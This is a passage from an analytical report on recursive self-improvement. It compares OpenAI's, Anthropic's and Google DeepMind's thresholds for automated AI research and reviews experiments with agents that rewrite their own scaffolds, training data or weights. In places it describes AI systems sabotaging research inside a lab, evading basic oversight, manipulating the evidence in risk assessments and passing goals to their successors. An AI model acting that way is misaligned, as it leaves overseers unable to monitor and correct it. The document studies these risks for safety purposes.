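OpenAI uses adjectives to separate the broad and narrow senses of RSI. The standards proposal says that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", and the research intern announcement distinguishes "rapid RSI" and "full RSI" from progress towards RSI in general. Under the broad definition, OpenAI's researchers already take part in RSI whenever their agents help to build the next model, but under the framework's definition RSI has not started. An earlier OpenAI essay referred to "systems capable of recursive self-improvement", which makes RSI sound like an ability that a single system has or lacks.

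The proposed standards mostly concern the research process. They would cover how to measure progress relevant to RSI, how much autonomous research goes on inside an AI company, and which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review. A company could report on all of these without knowing whether any of its systems had changed itself.

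## What Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's research thresholds cover

Anthropic and Google both define their thresholds for AI research by how much of their researchers' work AI could do and how fast AI progress has become. Neither uses the term "self-improvement" in its threshold. They differ on how much acceleration is required and whether a forecast of it is enough.

### Anthropic's two tests

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since 2023.

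Anthropic's relevant threshold, "Automated R&D in key domains", covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers" in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI R&D, because models are probably strongest there and their ability is easier to assess. It also thinks that rapid AI progress alone could bring about all the other dangers in the policy very quickly.

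Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. Its models could become able to do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research.

The replacement test depends on what the models could do, so Anthropic could meet it while keeping its whole staff. The skills can also be spread across several models. But together the models must be able to do all of the work. If they did 99 percent of it but could not choose which idea gets the next large training run, they would fail the test, even though a company using them might already be working many times faster than before.

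The pace test could still apply to such a company. To meet it, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI's overall abilities to improve twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

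The last requirement resembles the condition that *r* is above 1 in GovAI's model. OpenAI's speed test has no such requirement.

### What it takes to double progress

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as achieving two years' worth of progress at the baseline rate in one year. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, giving a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one.

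Anthropic adds that doubling the inputs to research, such as researchers' productivity, does not necessarily double progress. GovAI's equation gives a rough estimate of how large the difference could be. In the earlier example with a λ of 0.6, doubling research effort makes algorithms improve 52 percent faster, which raises their yearly gain from 3-fold to 5.3-fold. Compute still triples, since the extra research does not produce chips. The total gain is about 16-fold, and overall progress is only 26 percent faster than the baseline.

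The table applies the same calculation to other cases. It ignores the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would raise the effort required.

| Case | Compute gain in a year | Algorithm gain in a year | Total | Pace compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Twice the research effort | 3× | 5.3× | 16× | 1.26 |
| 6.2 times the research effort | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |
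| Compute grows twice as fast | 9× | 3× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Compute and algorithms both improve twice as fast | 9× | 9× | 81× | 2 |

If compute keeps growing at its normal rate, algorithms have to make three ordinary years of progress in one, so the threshold is much harder to reach than the word "double" implies.

In the last row, half of the acceleration comes from adding chips faster. Automation could still account for a "substantial" part of the doubling, so this case might pass, even though automation alone would not have been enough.

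The example also measures what goes into a model, while the threshold refers to what models can do. If returns diminish, an 81-fold scale-up might improve ability by less than two normal years of progress would, so Anthropic needs a reliable measure of ability to apply the threshold.

### How the wording moved from one model to the pace of research

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was closer to the single-system view. It had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, the same ability to survive and spread that OpenAI studies separately. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing but no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards. It also added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development, because such AI might make progress too fast and unpredictable for the company to evaluate.

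In March 2025, Anthropic split the new threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work. It would reach the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in compute and efficiency.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that the danger at the AI R&D-4 threshold generally came from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company, rather than from theft of the model's weights. Once a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

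On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. It acknowledged that judging whether its models were below the threshold was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like.

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. This version has no entry-level threshold, so a model now meets the threshold only if it could replace the entire research staff, not just its most junior members. Anthropic says adding earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible, but it has not done so.

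Sabotage now has its own row, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", which includes AI systems with an opportunity to manipulate how a company trains their successors. This row is the policy's closest match to the single-system view's concern about goals, but it requires neither acceleration nor self-modification. A model with modest research ability could fall under it if the company relied heavily on the model and gave it access to sensitive systems.

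Anthropic has also reworded the pace test twice since the rewrite. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 specified progress. In that version, Anthropic compared progress only with the rate it would expect without AI's help, and required only that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration. Version 3.4 added the historical baseline and changed "could" to "seems likely to".

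Suppose progress used to be 9-fold a year, but ideas have become so hard to find that people alone would now manage only 3-fold. With AI's help, progress stays at 9-fold. That is twice the rate expected without AI, because two 3-fold gains multiply to 9-fold, so it would satisfy the comparison in version 3.1. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the old 9-fold rate, which would mean 81-fold a year.

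Anthropic deliberately excluded the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. It argues that progress may well then continue at the same pace, and the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". This is a reasonable choice for a warning about acceleration, but it means that AI could take over nearly all of a company's research, and people could lose track of how the research works, without the company meeting the pace test. The replacement test would not be met either until AI could do the last task left to humans.

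Anthropic also uses "recursive self-improvement" more broadly here than in its June 2026 essay, which defined it as an AI system able to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. People and many different AI systems working together could pass the pace test without any such system.

Setting the historical baseline is also difficult because Anthropic has to decide what caused its past progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company was fairly confident in August that its 2025 speed-up came from factors other than AI. A speed-up without significant help from AI can become part of the baseline if it lasts for three generations of models. If such a speed-up raised the normal rate from 9-fold to 12-fold a year, for example, Anthropic would need a 144-fold gain in a year to double the rate, instead of an 81-fold one.

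### Whose progress the baseline measures

The replacement test is about Anthropic, since it refers to "our models" and the company's own researchers. The pace test refers to "AI progress" and "AI aggregate capabilities", which could mean Anthropic's models or the best models from any developer.

The wording of version 3.0 suggested progress across the whole field, because Anthropic was founded in 2021 and had no progress of its own to measure in 2018. The current wording fits a single company better. It distinguishes automation from increases in headcount and compute, which a developer knows in detail only for itself. Model generations are also easiest to count within one developer's series. In practice, Anthropic seems to measure its own progress, since the filings Zinner quotes refer to "our rate of development" and "our overall rate of progress".

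Even if the progress is Anthropic's, the policy does not specify whose automation counts as the cause. A rival might automate its research and publish several new training methods. If Anthropic adopted them and its models started to improve twice as fast, the rival's automation would be a plausible cause of the doubling.

### Plans for one company and recommendations for all

For each threshold, Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do and, in a separate column, those it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

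Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. The company now considers risk reduction a collective action problem, because the overall risk depends on several developers. If one careful developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

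For automated R&D, the company column lists systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and ambitious research into new security methods. Anthropic also plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It will publish its progress in risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. Anthropic also planned to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal, which focused on safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, as complete in October 2026.

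The industry column is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the developer's models. It should argue the same about its own employees, including its chief executive, and show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. By this stage AI might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so analysts would also have to consider whether AI systems had manipulated the evidence. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

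Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match or exceed their protections.

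Neither commitment applies if several developers are similarly advanced and one of them has weak safeguards. That may well be the usual situation in an industry where competitors are only months apart. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but does not promise to.

### A threshold met by forecast

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its share prospectus, a document for investors filed with the US securities regulator. Zinner compares three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it acknowledged that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it reported that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from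 future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain, and the model did not seem close to being able to replace the research staff. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about how the company expects its research to develop.

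The words "observe or expect" allow Anthropic to make this kind of decision. This is useful because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, but outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic has not said publicly which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The evidence about past acceleration was already open to dispute. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July.

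The declaration also leaves open how several of Anthropic's commitments apply. These commitments cover "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that cross the automated R&D threshold. For example, outside review becomes compulsory when a risk report covers such a model and leaves out important information. But the pace test describes a rate of progress, so if a company passes it because of its overall progress, it is unclear which model, if any, is highly capable. The commitments about competitors are easier to apply to a forecast, because they include models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". The company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

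### Google's acceleration and automation levels

Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. The framework applies to the models that Google DeepMind develops. Its main thresholds are called "Critical Capability Levels", and two of them concern machine learning R&D (ML R&D), Google's term for AI R&D.

A model reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate as a result. It reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable, at roughly the same total cost.

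Google's acceleration level depends on a model's use and its effects. A very capable model that Google trained but never used for research could not reach it, whereas Anthropic could consider such a model's expected effect. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its Critical Capability Levels to get some warning. These can be based on test results and expert judgement, and Google prepares a response when a model reaches one.

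Google does not say how much acceleration is "substantial". A 26 percent acceleration, as in the earlier example of doubled research effort, might qualify, although it would fall far short of Anthropic's doubling. Like Anthropic, Google does not say whether "AI progress" means its own or the industry's. Because Google compares progress with historical rates, a model that only prevented a slowdown would not reach the level.

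"Any team" most naturally means whichever team one chooses. On that reading, if Google had 50 such teams, a model that could replace only 49 of them would not reach the level. The level would be much easier to reach if automating a single team were enough. Even on the stricter reading, automating every team separately is slightly less than automating the organisation, because someone still has to divide compute between the teams. Google's cost condition is stricter than Anthropic's, so a model that did the work for four times the cost of the staff could pass Anthropic's replacement test but not reach Google's level.

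Google says it may use its own experience of speeding up research as evidence for both levels. A company testing for misuse has to allow for criminals who work harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model. But Google does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into ML R&D than it does, so a model that has not accelerated research at Google is unlikely to have hidden research abilities that others will soon find.

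### Why workflows lower the recommended security

Google recommends security level 3 for the acceleration threshold and level 4 for the automation threshold, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Higher levels aim to protect a model's weights from stronger attackers. Level 3 may include measures that stop anyone from accessing the weights alone, and level 4 adds measures to isolate the weights and strengthen the protection of data centres.

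The difference arises because Google expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". A thief who copied the weights would therefore get only part of that speedup. Suppose Google's teams work three times as fast with a model connected to their code, experiment records and automated graders, but only one and a half times as fast with the bare model. Someone who stole only the weights might get the smaller gain. Google concludes that the reduced importance of the weights is a reason not to adopt security measures that would substantially slow its own innovation.

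This reasoning fits the view that a research organisation is what improves. Whether it justifies weaker security depends on how hard the workflows are to rebuild. An agent good enough to accelerate Google's research might be able to write much of the workflow code. A thief who could reach the weights might also be able to steal that code. Google's staff, chips and lessons from failed experiments would be harder to copy.

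Google no longer relies on this argument at the automation level. It warns that anyone with enough computing power, including AI systems themselves, could use such a model to quickly reach much more powerful abilities. If a model can do a whole team's work, its weights contain most of the skill that a thief would otherwise lack. In this respect, Google's reasoning is closer to the single-system view, although the thief could also use the stolen model to build a different one.

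Google emphasises that the whole industry must adopt level 4 security for this threshold, much as Anthropic places its most demanding safeguards in the industry column. Google can still go ahead with weaker security than it recommends if it judges this to be adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

### Research ability and misalignment in one domain

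Version 3.0 of Google's framework, from September 2025, had a separate, exploratory category for misalignment. Version 3.1 combined it with ML R&D. OpenAI had done the opposite in 2025, separating self-improvement from a model's ability to act autonomously and resist shutdown.

Google explains that models' research ability, if not properly managed, could reduce society's overall ability to deal with AI risks. It therefore treats this ability as worsening misalignment, misuse and other dangers. Research ability and misalignment are also worth considering together because a misaligned model that automates research could pass its goals on to its successors.

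The combined category starts with a lower threshold called "Stealth and Situational Awareness". A model reaches it if it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk, including from internal use. The acceleration and automation levels are higher and call for stronger safeguards.

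For misuse, Google requires deployment safeguards only before it releases a model outside the company. In the combined category, it also requires them before "high-risk" internal deployments, and gives automating ML R&D as an example. At the acceleration and automation levels, Google must also prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. These deployment rules do not prevent Google from developing the model further.

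The rule for internal use is hard to apply to the acceleration level as worded. A model can reach that level only after it has accelerated research, but the review is supposed to happen before the model starts such work. Google would have to act on an alert threshold or some other forecast to finish the review in time.

The combined categories still have separate tests. A model could be good at evading oversight but poor at research, or it could greatly accelerate research while remaining easy to monitor. None of the levels depends on whether a model changes itself.

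Google's testing procedure might still detect some self-modification. The company generally treats versions from the same main training run as one model, and it checks for important new abilities when a post-training run finishes. If an agent retrained itself through post-training, the new version should therefore get a check. Rewriting only its scaffold would not trigger that check, because the agent's weights would stay the same. Google tries to allow for scaffold improvements by giving models suitable scaffolds during its tests.

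### The three frameworks compared

Of the three developers, only OpenAI uses the phrase "recursively self improving" in a threshold, but none of the three requires a model to change itself. The thresholds differ mainly in the size of the unit they cover and in whether the company looks at ability, use or the pace of progress.

| Developer and label | Unit | Test | Must a model change itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
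| OpenAI, AI Self-improvement: High | One model's effect on the company's researchers | Equivalent to giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | No |
| OpenAI, AI Self-improvement: Critical | One research agent, or the pace of new model generations | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No, despite the phrase "recursively self improving" |
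| Anthropic, Automated R&D: replacement test | The company's entire research staff | Models could do all of the work at no more than five times the cost | No |
| Anthropic, Automated R&D: pace test | AI progress, apparently Anthropic's own | Progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, with automation a plausible cause and further acceleration likely | No |
| Google, ML R&D acceleration level 1 | AI progress resulting from a model's use | Progress is substantially faster than its historical rate | No |
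| Google, ML R&D automation level 1 | Any Google team that works on improving AI capabilities | A model could do all of the team's work at about the same cost | No |

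## Do systems that modify themselves get better at doing so?

Researchers have built many AI systems that change themselves. Most rewrite their scaffolds, some generate their own training data, and a few edit their own weights. These systems allow a test of the single-system view, which requires each version to improve on the last and also be better at making the next one.

### Lasting and recursive gains

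Suppose two agents each solve 50 percent of the tasks on a test and then modify themselves five times.

| Round | Agent A: gain | Agent A: score | Agent B: gain | Agent B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 54 | 2 | 52 |
| 2 | 4 | 58 | 3 | 55 |
| 3 | 4 | 62 | 4 | 59 |
| 4 | 4 | 66 | 5 | 64 |
| 5 | 4 | 70 | 6 | 70 |

Both agents finish at 70 percent, so their final scores alone can't distinguish them. Agent A's gain is lasting because it keeps every change, but its fifth round adds no more than its first. A program that never got better at finding changes could produce the same record. Agent B adds more in each round than in the one before, as it would if it were getting better at improving itself, which would be a recursive gain.

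Even agent B's record does not prove that it got better at modifying itself. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) point out in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that an agent and its improver, the part that proposes changes, usually change together. Agent B's fifth round might add 6 points only because the fourth left a fault that was easy to fix. Agent A might have become a better improver while the remaining tasks got harder, which would hide its progress.

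A "swap test" can distinguish between these explanations. Researchers give an early improver and a later one the same starting agent and budget, then compare the resulting agents. If agent B's original improver also adds 6 points to the version that scores 64, B has not become better at improving itself. To show that gains keep growing, researchers would have to repeat the test at several stages.

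### Agents that rewrite their scaffolds

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) described the first widely noted system of this kind. The system uses tests in place of the proofs in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. It starts with one coding agent that has two tools, a command line and a file editor, and keeps an archive of every working version.

In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. A working version joins the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, since a later change might build on it.

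After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test that uses real faults in open-source software. The original agent had solved 20 percent. The new versions could view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and could make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The researchers kept the underlying language model, the tests and the rules for managing the archive the same throughout.

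They also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. It improved at first but soon levelled off, which suggests that letting the improver change was useful. This was not a swap test, because the improvers in the two runs were working on different agents. The researchers assumed that an agent that is better at coding is also better at modifying itself, since that is a coding task. The assumption is plausible but not always right. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper that includes a survey of such systems, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose designers found that an agent's test scores do not always reflect its potential for further improvement. The successor therefore judges an agent by how well its descendants do.

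*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to AI research. Its system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model, editing the code until it has used up a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's code and past grades, then rewrites that code. The system grades the new version on data that the research agent can't see and keeps it only if its grade is the best so far.

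AIDE² ran for eight days without human help. It tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that people had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat that agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the tasks used to choose the rewrites.

Chance can produce a record similar to the seven retained rewrites. Chen and colleagues calculate that if no proposal were better than the original and scores differed only through random noise, a loop that tried 99 proposals and kept every new best score would still accept about four on average. Two repeat runs of AIDE² accepted two and four. The outside benchmarks are therefore much better evidence of a real gain than the number of accepted rewrites.

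The eight-day run also wasn't single-system self-improvement in the strict sense, because the human-built agent did all the rewriting. Each accepted version became the next code for that agent to edit, but never did any editing itself.

Srikanth and colleagues tested that step separately by having the version from step 47 run the outer loop and comparing it with the human-built agent in the same role. Each made three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, and the human-built one after about 40. The researchers consider three runs each too few to show a difference, but more would have been too expensive.

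*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) removes the coding tests from the loop. Its system, ELITE, looks for weaknesses in its own code and proposes seven improvements. It applies each one separately to the same parent version, and an ordinary program checks that the resulting versions run. The language model then reads the working versions, selects the changes that fit together and writes a single new version that combines them. If that version passes a stricter check that it works, it becomes the next parent.

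In ELITE, the language model, the procedure and the checks stayed fixed. In three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, ELITE's average score on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, rose from 60.0 to 85.6 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 percent from the same start, but ELITE did better on two other benchmarks that neither system had used for self-improvement.

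The DeepSeek run that Ren and colleagues analysed in detail looks very different from agent B's record. The first accepted change raised the score from 60.0 to 81.7 percent. The next four added only 5 points in total, or three tasks out of 60, and two of the accepted changes lowered the score. The gains were more even in a separate experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 and another scaffold, where the score rose from 71.7 percent to 73.3 after one accepted change, 80.0 after three and 83.3 after six. Neither record shows whether the later agents were better at making improvements. The smaller gains later in the DeepSeek run may only mean that few easy tasks were left.

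### Agents that rewrite the improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next change, and the agents could not alter it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure part of the code that an agent can rewrite. Agents still could not change the language model, the tests or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

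Researchers first let agents improve at predicting which research papers conferences would accept and at designing reward functions for simulated robots. These agents added memory and ways of tracking their own results. The researchers then froze the improvers and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Over 50 rounds, the original improver typically produced no gain, while the improvers from the earlier runs produced large gains.

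Chen and colleagues do not count this as a swap test because the experiment moved the task-solving part of the agent along with the improver. The version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November, after their review period ended, reports a further comparison in which the transferred improver accounted for nearly all of the benefit. This is fairly strong evidence that the improver had become better in a way that was useful outside the original tasks. However, the original improver was a weak baseline. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and the original improver usually left the score at zero. *Hyperagents* states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

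### Models that make their own training data

A model can also improve by producing examples for its own training. In STaR, an early system from 2022, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems. An automatic check keeps the reasoning that leads to correct answers, a training program adjusts the weights on those examples, and the new model repeats the process. People provide the problems, the check and the training program. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) compares newer methods for coding agents and also fixes the starting model, the scaffold and a budget of three rounds of 12,000 training tasks.

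This approach depends heavily on the check. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues discuss, a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them. Based on those judgments alone, it would have seemed to improve steadily, but its accuracy on a hidden test did not change.

The clearest case of a recursive gain comes from MetaRSI, which Chen and colleagues place among systems that modify data and training pipelines. Its developers had the original improver work on one copy of a system and an updated improver work on an identical copy. Both improvers had the same budget, and neither could see the test data. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, about 47 percent more. Swap tests are designed to detect this kind of difference. Because the experiment compared two improvers at one starting point, it doesn't show that the next update would bring another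 increase of that size.

### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model direct access to its own weights. The software blocked any attempt to start training, so the model had to decide which weights to change and by how much.

The model first receives its graded answers to math practice problems. It can then write code to read and change its weights, run itself up to 20 times, and compare its answers with and without an edit. The researchers' software then tests the edit once on practice problems the model hasn't used, and the model decides whether to submit or withdraw the edit. People chose the problems, the tools and the limits, and ruled out changes to some parts of the network.

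The model withdrew in five of eight sessions and submitted an edit in three. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent by adding 0.5 to one type of setting throughout the network. The original model often reached the length limit before finishing an answer, and the edited model did so less often. Much of the improvement may therefore come from finishing in time rather than from better reasoning.

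In Fan and colleagues' plot, the accuracy of the latest submitted version rises over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, so the edited model never made the next edit. The experiment is closer to eight separate attempts by the same model than to eight rounds of self-improvement. The researchers leave further rounds to future work.

Model size made a large difference. The smallest model in the same family, with 2 billion weights, made no edit. The 4-billion and 9-billion models added random noise to their own weights, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. The 27-billion model instead measured how its internal activity differed between finished and unfinished answers. Larger models may do better still, but Fan and colleagues did not test any.

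### What researchers have tested

Few studies check whether the improver has become better. Chen and colleagues reviewed 114 studies available by mid-October 2026, 90 of which describe their own systems as RSI. Twenty-six of those 90 claim to have produced a better improver, and almost all of them report some related comparison. But only four, including the MetaRSI study, gave an earlier and a later improver the same starting point and an equal budget. The later improver did better in three of these, and the fourth had mixed results. Only 22 percent of the 90 studies ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results independently.

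In September 2026, Wu, Xu and colleagues published a survey with the same title as the earlier survey of 1,250 papers, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that nobody has yet shown reliably accelerating self-improvement. The newer experiments from November don't change this conclusion.

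The evidence against the single-system view is also weaker than it may seem. Most of these systems kept the same language model throughout, so they could improve only as much as a better scaffold allowed. A system that could also train a stronger model might keep improving for longer, but each round would take much more time and compute, which is one reason academic researchers rarely build one.

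### The cost of checking

A system that modifies itself has to find out whether each change helped, and this can take more computation than the work it was built to do. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured this computation by counting the tokens that the models read and wrote. They tested agents running on two different models, with one series of 105 software tasks and another of 89 command-line tasks. The agents could learn from tasks they had finished, but only their first attempt at each task counted.

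Three methods, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, repeatedly tested new versions of the agent or its skills on earlier tasks. The researchers compared them with an agent that never changed and with one that only kept a short note about its failures, without testing whether the note helped. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two task series and two models.

| Method | Average accuracy | Total tokens (millions) | Share of all tokens spent on verification |
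|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 54.5% | 932 | None |
| Short note | 59.2% | 951 | None |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2,553 | 48% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3,036 | 54% |
| RRSI | 54.9% | 2,727 | 61% |

Verification accounted for 74.8 to 93.6 percent of the tokens these three methods used for improvement, or roughly half to three-fifths of all their tokens. All three used more tokens to improve the agent than to do the tasks. The short note did at least as well with about a third as many tokens.

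The comparison somewhat favours cheap methods, because the cost of finding an improvement could be spread over at most 89 tasks. A company that uses an agent millions of times can afford to spend much more on finding a better version. The study also used only one task order and did not repeat the runs, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

The need to check each new version also limits how short the rounds of self-improvement in Yudkowsky's argument can be, even for an agent that only rewrites its scaffold. AIDE² took about two hours per proposal on average, and grading the new versions cost far more than writing them.

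ELITE avoids some of the cost. A run took 4.9 hours and about $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine on the same model. Ren and colleagues also tried a version that tested all seven proposals and kept the best one. In its single run, this version scored 91.7 percent on SWE-bench Pro, which was higher than ELITE's average, but it scored lower than ELITE on the two other benchmarks. More testing can improve an agent's performance on the test without improving its other work as much.

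### Loops that use several companies' models

A developer that looks only at its own models could miss much of this progress, because most of these systems improved without any change to the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0 percent of a set of SWE-bench tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine's original scaffold, and 59.5 percent in the best scaffold that an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote during the self-improvement run. A developer that tested the newer model only in the original scaffold would have greatly underestimated what it could do.

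A loop can also involve more than one company. In AIDE², Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 powered the agent that did the rewriting, Google's Gemini 3 Flash powered the research agent, and a third company, Weco AI, wrote the software and ran the experiment. Testing either model alone would not measure what the combination can do. Anthropic's replacement test and Google's automation level concern the work of each company's own researchers, so neither would directly cover a loop that automated Weco AI's research.

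Developers could reduce this gap by testing their models in the best scaffolds available anywhere and repeating the tests when better ones appear. This would mainly reveal lasting gains. To find out whether the gains are recursive, they would also have to run swap tests on their research agents. The results would help them judge whether further acceleration seems likely, as part of Anthropic's pace test requires.

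## What company data show about research automation

On the view that AI takes over the work of research teams, a company's research should speed up as AI does more of the work. In 2026 the large developers began to publish relevant figures on the share of the work that AI does, how productive researchers are, and how fast AI is improving. AI's share of the work can rise sharply even if the pace of AI improvement barely changes.

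### From share of work to pace of progress

Suppose a research team does 100 units of work a week. The company gives it agents, which do another 300 units while the people still do their 100. AI now does 300 of 400 units, or 75 percent. But most of the agents' work is things nobody would have bothered to do before, such as extra charts and repeated checks, and a unit of the agents' work is worth on average only 5 percent as much as a unit of the people's work. The agents add the equivalent of 15 units, so the team's research output rises by 15 percent.

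A 15 percent increase in labour output speeds up research by less than 15 percent, because research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa (2026) cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research grows with the 0.55 power of labour if compute stays the same. On this formula, the increase makes research about 8 percent faster. If half of normal AI progress comes from larger training runs, as in Anthropic's example where compute and algorithms each triple in a year, AI progress as a whole speeds up by about 4 percent.

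The table repeats the calculation for agents whose work is worth more.

| Value of agents' work, per unit, compared with people's | Share of work done by AI | Research output | Pace of research | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 1.15× | 1.08× | 1.04× |
| 50% | 75% | 2.5× | 1.66× | 1.33× |
| 100% | 75% | 4× | 2.14× | 1.57× |

In all three cases, the company could truthfully report that AI does three-quarters of its research work. Conversely, an agent that found one very good training method would speed up progress while doing almost none of the work.

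### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the share of AI R&D done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent in the five months to August 2026. Anthropic's definition of such work resembles level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, at which an AI system completes most of a task from a high-level request.

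The 26 percent is a share of all current research work, not of the work people used to do. If people did as much work as before, and lightly supervised agents added 35 units for every 100 that people did, the agents' share would be 26 percent.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data. Todd concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could almost fully automate it by the end of that year.

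Such forecasts depend heavily on the assumed curve. The share would reach 90 percent in October 2026 if it kept growing exponentially at the rate implied by Anthropic's two figures, in January 2027 if it followed the S-shaped curve typical of many new technologies, and in September 2027 if it kept rising by 5 percentage points a month. The rest of the work may also be harder to hand over than the first quarter of it.

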